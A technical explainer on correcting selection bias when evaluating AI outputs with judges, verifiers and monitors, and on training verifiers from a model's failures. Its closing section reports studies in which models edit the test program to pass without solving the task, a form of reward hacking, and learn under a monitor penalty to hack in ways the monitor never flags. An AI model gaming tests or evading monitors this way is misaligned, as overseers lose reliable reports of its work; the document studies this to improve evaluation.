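When a developer controls which outputs people review, π is known by design, so even a poor judge can't bias the result. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses this to plan how many human ratings a study needs. Let n* be the number it would need without a judge, N the number of outputs that the judge rates, and R² the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings can predict. Solving Kim's variance formula for the number of human ratings gives

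n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

With n* = 200, R² = 0.7 and N = 2,000, people have to rate only 65 outputs. However many outputs the judge rates, people still have to rate at least n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. With an R² of 0.1, a judge can replace at most a tenth of the human ratings.

The developer has to estimate R² from a pilot study. If the pilot estimate is 0.7 but the true figure is 0.4, the 65 ratings give the precision of about 106 ratings instead of the planned 200. The resulting estimate is still unbiased.

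People can also review more of the outputs that the judge rates less accurately. Kim's example has two groups of 500 outputs, with an R² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. The plan with the fewest human ratings takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. By the same formula, sampling both groups at the same rate would take only slightly more, about 101. Oversampling the first group is much less efficient. A plan with 150 ratings from the first group and 45 from the second uses 195 in all and is no more precise than the 94-rating plan. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a related approach called active inference, in which an investigator with a limited budget chooses strategically which cases to label.

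### Corrections that assume random labels

Most recent methods for correcting an AI judge assume that people labelled a simple random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main approaches. One is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, the formula given earlier for estimating the share of bad outputs from a monitor's flag rate, recall and false-positive rate. The other, prediction-powered inference (PPI), takes the judge's average and adds the average difference between human and judge labels. PPI is the doubly robust formula with the judge's verdict as m and the same π for every case. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight if they are uninformative.

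Chen, Lu and colleagues tested these methods on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. They used three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 comparisons each, and two AI judges. In each of 1,000 trials they treated a random 10% of the human choices as known and estimated the overall win rate. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the judge's uncorrected 90% confidence interval never contained the true rate. The PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time in all six combinations and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Plain PPI intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which makes them nearly useless for a number between 0 and 1.

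However, a standard interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would be about 0.25 wide. The correction removed the judges' bias, but using the judges did not make the estimate more precise. By the paper's accuracy figures, they could predict only about 2% to 22% of the variation in human choices. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for normally distributed data, a judge improves precision only if its correlation with the true outcome is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. With 49 labels the threshold is 0.146, and both judges' correlations were just below that on one of the three pairs.

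*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also relies on independent random samples, one with human and judge labels and a larger one with judge labels only. Even with random samples, these corrections can fail in other ways:

- **The judge has already seen the labels.** Song and colleagues tested PPI++ on housing data with a prediction model trained partly on the labels used for the correction. Its 90% intervals for one coefficient contained the true value only 51% of the time, compared with 89% when the training data was separate. The same could happen to a developer who fine-tunes a judge on human labels and then corrects it with those labels.
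- **The judge's errors differ between models.** *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction may suit one model better than another. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers from any model, but 20% of model A's wrong answers and 40% of model B's, which are more persuasive. If B is right 60% of the time, a Rogan–Gladen correction based on A's error rates puts B at 71%.
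- **The human labels contain errors.** If reviewers pass a fifth of the wrong answers, a true accuracy of 73% looks like 78%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for known human error rates, but only if human and judge errors are independent once the true label is fixed. That fails if both fall for the same persuasive answers.

### Corrections that model the selection

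Human raters may skip disturbing outputs, or rate a different mix of outputs from the one the system will produce in use. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, handle both problems by giving each completed rating the weight

(frequency in the target population / frequency in the rated population) / π

Here π is the probability that the rater completes the rating. The doubly robust formula combines these weights with a model that predicts human ratings, partly from the ratings of an AI judge prompted to answer as a particular kind of person.

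Estimating the weights is difficult when X includes text, because dividing one uncertain estimate by another can produce very large errors. Guerdan and colleagues therefore use a Riesz loss to train a single model that estimates the whole weight directly. They tested it on fully synthetic data and on two sets of real conversations, PRISM and DICES, in which they varied the selection artificially. The table shows how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true average rating.

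| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the kept ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI (PPI with a learned link between judge and human ratings) | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weight built from two models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weight estimated directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Weighting alone was off by an average of 25 points on PRISM's 100-point scale, compared with 1.3 points when the selection was ignored. So weights that are safe when a developer sets them can make the estimate much worse when a model has to infer them from text. The doubly robust version with directly estimated weights was off by about half a point.

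These results are averages over many levels of selection and judge quality. GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings for PRISM, while DICES used real human ratings and gave the weaker result, 86%. The simulations also didn't test what happens when raters skip outputs for reasons that aren't in the records.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study the same combination of problems for a fixed prediction model. They have selectively labelled data from one hospital and unlabelled records from another where the model may be used. A company faces the same situation if it has reviewed some of an old AI agent's transcripts and none of its successor's. If a type of transcript is three times as common for the new agent, and people reviewed 10% of the old agent's transcripts of that type, each of those labels gets a weight of 3 / 0.1 = 30.

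In tests on real patient records with simulated outcomes, the doubly robust estimate had the least bias in all three hospitals whose patients differed from the original ones. Methods that corrected for only one of the two problems could be badly wrong. Ulichney and Coston then violated each assumption in turn. Their estimator stayed unbiased when labels became scarce for some kinds of cases. When an unrecorded variable affected both the labelling and the outcome, every method became more biased as that variable's influence grew.

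When Song and colleagues made expensive homes 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a label, all the methods they tried also gave biased results, including the standard analysis of labelled cases alone. Comparing the recorded features of labelled and unlabelled cases can't reveal this type of selection, because those features can match even when the outcomes differ.

### Heckman's model of hidden selection

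Selective labels are hardest to correct when the earlier decision used unrecorded information. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and the loan officer may have judged them partly on an interview that left no record. An AI approver creates the same problem if it uses information that is missing from the records.

Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated this bias as the result of leaving a variable out of a regression, and used the method to study women's labour supply. The model has two equations. For an AI approver, let Q be a numerical quality rating that is available only for approved outputs:

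approval: the approver keeps the output if Zγ + u > 0

quality: Q = Xβ + ε

Z and X are recorded features, γ and β are their coefficients, and u and ε represent everything unrecorded. The model assumes that u and ε are jointly normal with correlation ρ and standard deviations 1 and σ, respectively. If ρ is positive, the approver's decisions reflect something unrecorded that tends to make outputs better.

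The bias follows in three steps:

1. Because u and ε are jointly normal, ε = ρσu + v, where v is independent of u and averages zero.
2. Write c for Zγ. The approver keeps an output if u > −c. The average of u among kept outputs is therefore the integral of u × φ(u) from −c upward, divided by the probability of approval, Φ(c). Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The integral equals φ(c), so the average is φ(c)/Φ(c).
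3. The average quality of kept outputs is therefore Xβ + ρσλ(c), where λ(c) = φ(c)/Φ(c) is called the inverse Mills ratio.

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the approver keeps outputs whenever u is above zero, which is half of them. Then λ(0) = 0.399/0.5 = 0.798, and the kept outputs are on average 0.5 × 0.798 ≈ 0.40 standard deviations better than the full set. This bias would be 0.88 standard deviations if the approver kept only the best-looking 10%, and 0.10 if it kept 90%.

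The bias can also be large when outputs are either good or bad. If half of all outputs are good, the approver keeps half, and the normal variables underlying quality and approval have a correlation of 0.5, then two thirds of the kept outputs are good.

Heckman's two-step method first fits a model of approval to all outputs, kept and rejected, and uses it to calculate λ for each kept output. It then regresses quality on X and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and selection no longer biases the estimate of β. Because the first step uses rejected outputs, the developer needs their recorded features, but not their quality ratings.

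To separate the two effects reliably, the developer also needs a variable that affects approval but is otherwise unrelated to quality. A randomly assigned approval threshold would work, because the outputs given a strict threshold and those given a lenient one would be equally good on average before filtering. Any difference in quality between the outputs kept from each group would then come from selection.

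Without such a variable, the method relies entirely on the curvature of λ, which is slight over the usual range. As c goes from −1 to 1, λ falls from 1.53 to 0.29. At c = 0 it is 0.80, while a straight line between those endpoints would give 0.91. A regression can therefore barely distinguish λ from X. In *Foul or Fair?*, a survey of simulation studies, Puhani (1997) recommends checking for this problem first. If it is present, an ordinary, uncorrected regression on the kept cases is the most robust of the simple methods.

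The normality assumption matters most when the filter is strict. With ρ = 0.5 and half of the outputs kept, the bias is 0.40 standard deviations if u is normal, 0.35 if it follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, and 0.43 if it is uniform. If the approver keeps only 1%, the biases are 1.33, 1.74 and 0.86, respectively. The approver's yes-or-no decisions don't directly show which distribution is right. *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem* adds that non-normal data can make maximum-likelihood methods falsely indicate severe selection bias.

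Some data may need little correction, because where the approver keeps nearly every output of a certain kind, λ and the bias are both close to zero. Economists call the use of such cases "identification at infinity", and Toomet and Henningsen demonstrate it in their introduction to a software package for these models. This approach helps only if quality depends on the recorded features in the same way for other kinds of output.

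### Several decision-makers

If several approvers with different standards handle similar outputs, a lenient one will pass some that a strict one would have blocked, so their quality can be observed. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out how much this can reveal. They assume that decision-makers are assigned as if at random among cases with the same recorded features, that decision-makers differ in how often they approve, and that the choice of decision-maker doesn't change the true outcome. An approver that edits outputs before passing them would violate the last assumption.

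Suppose a company sends each answer at random to one of two approvers, and people then check every approved answer.

| | Strict approver | Lenient approver |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers approved | 40% | 80% |
| Share of all answers both approved and right | 38% | 66% |
| Possible accuracy of all answers | 38% to 98% | 66% to 86% |

Each lower limit is what the accuracy would be if every rejected answer were wrong, and each upper limit is what it would be if every one were right. Because the assignment was random, both groups have the same true accuracy apart from chance, so that accuracy must lie in both ranges. Chen, Li and Mao prove that taking the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit gives the narrowest range these conditions allow. Here the lenient approver's range is inside the strict approver's, so the narrowest range is 66% to 86%. With more approvers, or several types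 of answer, the two limits may come from different approvers.

An exact figure requires a stronger assumption. The lenient approver passes 40 percentage points more of all answers, and the share of all answers that are both passed and correct is 28 points higher, which suggests an accuracy of 28/40, or 70%. This equals the accuracy of all answers only if the answers whose approval depends most on the approver's standards are, on average, as accurate as other answers with the same recorded features. That would hold if all the approvers responded to unrecorded information in the same additive way.

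The assumption often won't hold, because a lenient approver tends to pass the borderline answers that a strict one rejects. If 40% of the answers that both would reject are right, the overall accuracy is 38 + 28 + 8 = 74%. Chen, Li and Mao consider the exact assumption too strong for many applications.

The researchers tested both approaches on 10,459 approved home-loan applications with known repayment outcomes, and hid some of the outcomes according to the decisions of ten simulated loan officers. Weighting by recorded features did about as well as ignoring the selection. A classifier trained to do well in the worst case within the range was more accurate than one trained on the exact formula, even in simulations where the exact formula was valid. They suggest the exact formula did worse because it divides one estimated quantity by another, which makes it unstable.

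### Worst-case bounds

With only one approver and no further assumptions, the developer can still calculate lower and upper bounds on overall accuracy. Suppose the approver passes 60% of outputs and 95% of those are right. Then 57% of all outputs are both approved and right (0.60 × 0.95). The rejected 40% have no labels and could be all wrong or all right, so overall accuracy lies between 57% and 97%.

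The range is always as wide as the share of outputs without labels, and checking more approved outputs doesn't narrow it. If the 95% is an estimate from a sample, the range has to be a little wider to allow for sampling error.

A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. If 50% accuracy is acceptable, the system passes anywhere in the range. If it needs 90%, at least 82.5% of the outputs the approver rejected would have to be right, and the developer can judge whether that is plausible. If experts are confident that between 20% and 60% of the rejected outputs are right, the range narrows to between 65% and 81%, but this narrower range is only as reliable as their judgment.

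Bounds can be more useful for comparing two overseers, because the difference in their accuracy depends only on the cases where they disagree. Suppose a new verifier gains 6 points of overall accuracy over the old one from labelled outputs, and the two disagree on unlabelled outputs that make up 5% of the total. The new verifier is then better by between 1 and 11 points, whatever the missing labels are. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) proves a related result for decision algorithms that affect two groups of people. In some cases, the available data can rule out an existing algorithm as a best trade-off between fairness and accuracy. It is then possible to construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing labels are.

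### Choosing a method

The table starts with the situation in which the developer knows most about the filter.

| What the developer knows | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every case's keep probability, all above zero | Weighting, or the doubly robust estimator if a judge has rated every case | A few labels with very large weights |
| Which recorded features the filter used, with overlap | Doubly robust estimator with estimated π and m | An unrecorded cause of selection |
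| That the filter used unrecorded information, and a variable that affects only selection | Heckman's model | Errors that are not normal, especially under a strict filter |
| That chance assigned cases to approvers with different standards | The range that all the approvers' results allow | A wide range if even the most lenient approver rejects many cases |
| The share of cases without labels, and little else | Worst-case bounds | A range too wide to settle the decision |

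New labels are the only remedy if the range includes both acceptable and unacceptable values and the developer can't defend any assumption that would narrow it. The same is true if the filter kept only correct answers and the developer needs to know how an overseer scores wrong ones. If the pipeline deleted the rejected outputs, the developer has to generate new ones to label. For decisions about live cases, getting new labels may require releasing some rejected cases at random.

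Labeling a small random sample of rejected outputs can make the estimate of overall accuracy much more precise. In the example with a range of 57% to 97%, suppose people check 100 randomly chosen rejected outputs and find that 40 are right. The estimate of overall accuracy is then 57 + 0.4 × 40 = 73%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 77% if the figure for approved outputs is exact. Labeling another 100 approved outputs instead would not have narrowed the 40-point range.

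## Train a verifier on a model's own answers

A verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones by training on both. Any model that practises on problems with known solutions produces many of each, but the standard way of training that model discards the wrong answers.

This standard method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the generator (the model that writes the answers) trains only on attempts whose final answer is right. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, a teacher model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and the problem is excluded if all 16 fail.

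The result suits a generator, which learns by imitating its training examples, but not a verifier. If every training example is right, a verifier that calls everything right makes no training errors, so the data can't teach it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The discarded failures also differ from one another in useful ways. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* found that a mathematics model tended to give a wider variety of wrong answers on harder problems. On some problems, though, the model failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. A verifier especially needs examples of these repeated mistakes, because a majority vote among the model's attempts would approve them. Failures can also help a generator. Adding selected failures, each followed by a correction, raised one model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 27.9% to 34.0%.

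Filters designed for generators may remove right answers as well as wrong ones. In *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025) first kept the answers that won a majority vote. They then dropped the 20% they judged least typical, which were those where the model's loss was furthest from its average loss on a few human-written examples. The second filter raised the generator's average accuracy from 34.0% to 40.4%. But a verifier using the same data would be trained on few right answers in an unusual form, and might learn to treat unusual answers as wrong.

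### Keeping the failures

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, gave the failures to the verifier. They started from STaR, a 2022 method that repeats rejection sampling over several rounds, and added a second dataset:

1. Fine-tune a base model on human-written solutions to get the first generator.
2. Sample 16 solutions to each training problem and check them against the known answer or, for code, a set of tests.
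3. Add the right solutions to the generator's data. Add all the solutions, with their labels, to the verifier's data.
4. Fine-tune the base model again on the enlarged generator data and return to step 2, for three rounds in total.
5. Pair right and wrong solutions to the same problem, and train the verifier to prefer the right one.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, a method for training on pairs. For a problem x with right solution y⁺ and wrong solution y⁻, it minimises

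loss = −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where r(y) = β log(V(y | x) / G(y | x))

V is the probability the verifier assigns to a solution, G is the solution's probability under the first generator, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant. Training therefore makes correct solutions more probable relative to incorrect ones.

Pairing solutions to the same problem stops a verifier from scoring well just by recognising which problems the model usually solves. The model studied in *Beyond Rejection Sampling* almost always solved about 40% of its problems and almost never solved about 18%. If the model got half its attempts right on the rest, a verifier that ignored the answers and only recognised which group a problem belonged to would be right about 79% of the time, but it would be useless for choosing between two answers to the same problem.

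The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same problem, so it doesn't teach the verifier to score answers to different problems on the same scale. That doesn't matter for picking the best of several answers to one problem, but a developer who wants one acceptance threshold for all problems has to calibrate the scores separately.

Pairing also gives more weight to problems of medium difficulty. Sixteen attempts give up to 64 pairs if eight are right, 15 if one is right and none if all are right. If all 16 are wrong, V-STaR can still pair them with the human-written solution. But in those pairs a person always wrote the right answer and a model always wrote the wrong one, so the verifier could learn to recognise the writing style instead of the error.

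Hosseini and colleagues tested V-STaR with LLaMA2 and CodeLLaMA models, using the verifier to choose among 64 candidate solutions. Accuracy was 6 to 17 percentage points higher than with earlier methods on mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher on code. Some of those earlier methods had no verifier and got only one attempt, so these gains overstate how much training on incorrect solutions helped. V-STaR also beat a version that drew all 48 solutions per problem in a single round. On one set of programming problems, improving the verifier from round to round raised accuracy more than improving the generator did, which suggests that the newer incorrect solutions were useful.

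### Verifiers trained on fresh attempts

*V_1* (2026) supports using recent failures. It trained a model both to write programs and to compare pairs of them. One version learned to compare programs it had just written, while another learned from programs the base model had written beforehand. The first version did better on every benchmark, probably because its training examples were closer to the programs it had to judge. Old failures can misrepresent the target population even if nobody filtered them.

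Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, also used the model's current attempts. At each step, the model answered each mathematics problem in a batch eight times, and a rule-based checker labelled the answers. They then selected equal numbers of right and wrong answers, spread across many problems, and rewarded the model for judging them correctly.

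They compared this with training the same models to solve the problems. The table shows how accurately each version judged another model's solutions.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't bring a matching improvement in verification. The results for the two smaller models support this, but the largest model's verification improved almost as much from learning to solve problems as from learning to verify. Training to verify made the models about as good at solving problems as training to solve them did.

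They still filtered their dataset based on the model's behaviour. They removed malformed and very long answers. They also removed every problem on which all the model's answers were wrong, because they considered such problems too hard to teach it much. The verifier will still have to judge answers to such problems in use.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained and tested on the opposite population, problems that the model Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, including some it never solved in 32 attempts. A model may miss the flaw in a failed attempt at such a problem but find it when it can compare the attempt with a reference solution. So they used one model as both teacher and student. They gave the teacher the problem, the attempt and the reference solution. They gave the student only the problem and the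 attempt, and trained it to match the teacher's verdict and written feedback.

In the tests, the generator revised its answer after each round of feedback, for up to 20 rounds. On problems the generator sometimes solved, accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On science questions selected in the same way, the figures were 42.4% and 11.4%. When both verifiers accepted the same share of answers, those accepted by the trained verifier were three to five times as likely to be right.

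Training on right-or-wrong labels alone helped only slightly. Wu and Raghunathan explain that such labels don't show a verifier where an answer goes wrong. The choice of problems may be another reason. More than 80% of first attempts at them are wrong, so a verifier can get most verdicts right by rejecting every answer.

### Wrong answers that pass

All these methods depend on the checker's labels. Let α be the solve rate, the share of attempts at a problem that are truly right. Let ε be the false-pass rate, the share of wrong attempts that the checker accepts. If the checker also accepts every right attempt, then it accepts α + (1 − α)ε of all attempts, and

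share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

The probability that at least one wrong answer passes in N independent attempts is 1 − (1 − (1 − α)ε)^N. The table gives both quantities for a checker that passes 5% of wrong answers.

| Solve rate | Accepted answers that are wrong | At least one false pass in 4 attempts | In 16 | In 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
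| 50% | 4.8% | 10% | 33% | 80% |
| 10% | 31% | 17% | 52% | 95% |
| 1% | 83% | 18% | 56% | 96% |

The checker is equally strict on every row, but hard problems supply far worse labels because they have so few right answers to accept.

Extra attempts bring more hard problems into the dataset, though they don't change the second column. Suppose half the problems have a solve rate of 80% and half have 1%, and the developer keeps the first accepted answer to each problem. With two attempts, the checker accepts an answer to 96% of the easy problems and 12% of the hard ones, and 10% of the kept answers are wrong. With 16 attempts, it accepts an answer to nearly all the easy problems and 63% of the hard ones, and 33% of the kept answers are wrong.

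In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in real data. They grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed before the checker accepted an answer, then had human experts and two AI judges re-examine a random sample of the accepted answers.

| Attempts needed | Wrong according to experts | According to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | According to Qwen2.5-72B |
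|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% | 7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% | 13% |

Each AI judge reported at most about half as many wrong answers as the experts did, so a developer auditing the labels with either one would badly underestimate the problem.

In another experiment, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the known answers with "0". The model produced an answer matching a false key 4.3% of the time with two attempts per problem and 28.1% of the time with 16. If attempts were independent, the two-attempt rate would imply about 30% for 16 attempts, close to the observed rate.

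False passes can cluster on particular problems. If a checker's average false-pass rate of 5% comes from accepting every wrong answer on 5% of problems and none on the others, extra attempts barely increase the number of affected problems. But checking again with the same program won't reveal the wrong answers it accepted. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites evidence that checker failures cluster by problem, although shared difficulty may explain part of this.

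The false-pass rate also depends on what the verifier is supposed to judge. In one study in the survey, a rule-based checker of final answers passed no wrong answers on a standard mathematics test, while a language-model verifier passed 33.6% of them. But if the verifier is also meant to judge the reasoning, even a perfect checker of final answers has false passes. *FAPO* (2025) reports faulty reasoning in 20% to 40% of the correct attempts by several language models. Many of the answers that Rao and colleagues' experts rejected probably had correct final answers but faulty reasoning, since the paper describes such answers as lucky guesses with broken logic.

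*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorted such solutions into six types with the help of human reviewers. In a "miracle step", the solution reaches a crucial result in a way the reviewers couldn't follow. A final-answer checker labels these solutions correct, so a verifier trained on its labels would learn to accept them.

### Right answers that fail

Checkers also reject correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each and collected 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two AI judges agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. That percentage is a share of the rejected answers, not of all the model's answers, as the paper's abstract states. The 87,000 are about 9% of the roughly one million answers generated.

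A person reviewed 200 of the 87,000 and found that the judges had been wrong about only one. This suggests that nearly all the answers they counted as right were right, but it doesn't show how many right answers they missed. An answer counted as right only if both judges accepted it, so the true share could be higher than 38.5%.

The most common causes were answers that included words, differences in formatting, and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. A verifier trained on the checker's labels would learn to reject answers with these features, and a test with the same labels would count those rejections as correct. Suppose the test has 1,000 accepted answers, all of them right, and 1,000 rejected answers, of which 385 are right. A verifier that copies the checker would score 100%, while one that makes no mistakes would score 81%.

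If the checker's error rate is constant, false rejections would do the most damage on easy problems. Suppose it rejects 10% of right answers and passes 5% of wrong ones. Then 30% of the rejected answers are right where the solve rate is 80%, but only 1% where it is 10%. However, the error rate may rise with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 49% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter. With those rejection rates, and still passing 5% of wrong answers, about 5% of rejected answers would be right where the solve rate is 10%, and about 2% where it is 80%.

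Xu and colleagues used their findings to train TinyV, a small verifier that re-examines only the answers the rule-based checker rejects. Training only on rejected answers does no harm in itself, because the same checker selects the cases in training and in use. The verifier would be a poor choice for judging all answers, because its training data contains no answers that the checker accepts.

### Training only on judgements that a stronger model shares

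When developers doubt a checker's accuracy, they often replace it with a stronger AI judge and keep only the examples on which another model agrees with that judge. SarcasmReasoner did this by comparing two judges' scores. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the verifier they were training as the other model.

The researchers collected eight answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, and GPT-4o labelled every answer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then wrote its own judgements, eight at a time. They removed duplicates and any judgements that contradicted GPT-4o's labels, then fine-tuned the small model on the remaining 20,000 or so.

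This is rejection sampling applied to the verifier's own output. If the small model agrees with GPT-4o in 90% of its judgements of one answer and 10% of its judgements of another, the first answer supplies nine times as many examples before duplicates are removed. An answer on which the two models never agree supplies none, so the filter removes the cases that the small model most needs to learn.

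Keeping only the answers on which the judge and the small model agree can lower or raise the share of wrong labels. Suppose the judge labels 95% of answers correctly and the small model 70%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of answers, and 2.2% of those labels are wrong, fewer than the judge's 5%. If the small model is also wrong wherever the judge is wrong, they agree on 75% of answers, and 6.7% of those labels are wrong. Shared errors are common among AI judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

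Filtering out disagreements also changes the mix of answers. According to the same survey, most answers that verifiers disagreed on were wrong. Filtering them out would remove many wrong answers that had fooled at least one verifier, and leave those that are easy to recognise as wrong. If the developer filters the test data this way too, the verifier will look more accurate than it is.

The training improved the small model's judgments on a fixed set of answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted. The small model accepted 62% of the right answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. GPT-4o labeled the answers for this test too, so the test couldn't detect errors that the small model had learned from GPT-4o. Such errors were probably few, since GPT-4o agreed closely with two human reviewers on a separate sample of 1,000 answers.

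The improvement didn't last when the verifier supplied rewards in reinforcement learning. As the generator changed, the verifier began to accept answers that GPT-4o judged wrong. The best average accuracy in that run was 55.6%, compared with 55.0% for a rule-based checker alone and 57.3% when the untrained small model assisted the checker. The experiment doesn't show that the agreement filter caused this failure. Huang and colleagues found that another fine-tuned verifier, which gave verdicts without written reasoning, remained accurate throughout a similar run. But accuracy on a fixed test set couldn't have predicted how either verifier would handle the generator's later answers.

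### Building the dataset

A developer should store every attempt, including malformed answers and attempts at problems the model never solved. The generator can still train on the accepted ones.

It makes sense to train the verifier on similar numbers of right and wrong answers from each problem, and to cap how many any one problem supplies. This stops the verifier from relying on the problem's difficulty, but it shifts the log-odds of its scores, as other filters on the true label do. Because the solve rate differs between problems, no single correction will fix every score. The developer should therefore calibrate and test the verifier on a random sample of the current generator's attempts, without balancing.

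Humans should label that sample, since AI judges can miss half of the false passes. They should also check some of the training labels, oversampling accepted answers to hard problems, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling when estimating the overall share of wrong labels.

Each label also needs a record of the checker that produced it, including its version and settings. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correctly rewritten answers. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of them. A developer who has kept the full attempts and the reference answers can relabel the whole dataset with a corrected checker, and people can then review the labels that changed.

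## Filter a model's training data with its monitor

A developer can also use a monitor to filter training data, by running it over a batch of outputs, deleting the flagged ones and training the next model on the rest. Suppose the batch has 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 80 of the bad ones and none of the good ones. Filtering then reduces the share of bad outputs from 10% to 2.2% (20 of the remaining 920). But the monitor has already passed those 20, so running it again on the kept data would flag nothing.

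The monitor's recall on the next model depends on why it missed those 20. If it misses bad outputs purely by chance, the survivors are no different from the ones it caught, and its recall on new outputs should stay near 80%. If it has a blind spot for one kind of failure, all 20 survivors are of that kind. Let s be the share of the next model's bad outputs that reproduce the surviving kind, and suppose the monitor still catches 80% of the others. Then

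recall on the next model = 0.8 × (1 − s)

The monitor's recall falls to 40% if half of the next model's failures are of the kind that survives filtering, and to zero if all of them are.

The developer sees only the monitor's flags, which covered 8% of the original outputs. If the next model fails 2.2% of the time, always in the way the monitor misses, the flag rate drops to zero, and it would stay there even if the failure rate later rose to 10% or 50%. A failure rate estimated from the flag rate and the old recall would be zero in every case, so the developer needs to audit unflagged outputs to see the change.

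### Hacks that pass the test

A small number of failures that survive filtering can have a large effect later. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an arithmetic task that makes this effect measurable. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It returns its solution and the program that tests it, and can edit both. It can therefore pass the test without solving the problem, which is a form of reward hacking. The researchers detect this by checking the expression against the original problem.

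OpenAI's o4-mini model wrote about 16,000 attempts, and Khalifa and colleagues kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Roughly 190 of these (about 1.2%) were hacks. The filter couldn't remove them because a hack passes the test by definition, so they entered the data as successes, just as wrong answers do when they pass a correctness check.

The researchers fine-tuned several models on the kept data, then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Six of eight models had never learned to hack from the same reinforcement learning alone, but after the fine-tuning, some of them hacked most of the time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero, and Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

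All the models almost never hacked right after fine-tuning, so a developer who tested them then would have found little wrong. The hacking appeared only once reinforcement learning began to reward it.

Another experiment tested how much the share of hacks matters. Each training set had 2,000 examples, with hacks making up 5%, 10% or 20%. A monitor that caught 80% of hacks and missed the rest at random would turn the 20% set into roughly the 5% set. For Llama3.2-3B, that filtering would only have delayed hacking, because the model's hacking rate eventually reached about 80% with all three sets. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19% with the 5% set, compared with roughly 45% to 52% with the other two.

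The hacking also spread to ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a public benchmark. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3% before any training to 38% after reinforcement learning. An AI judge identified the hacks, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial. The share excludes solutions that failed the visible tests, so part of the rise could come from fewer honest solutions passing.

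Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the same task to study a monitor with a deliberate blind spot. Their starting model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, hacked on 4.7% of attempts. The monitor could detect hacks on 2.0% of attempts, a recall of about 43%. They then ran reinforcement learning with a penalty for every flagged attempt. The final model hacked on about 26% of attempts, and the monitor flagged none of them. The researchers point out that a developer relying on this monitor might have concluded that the model never hacked.

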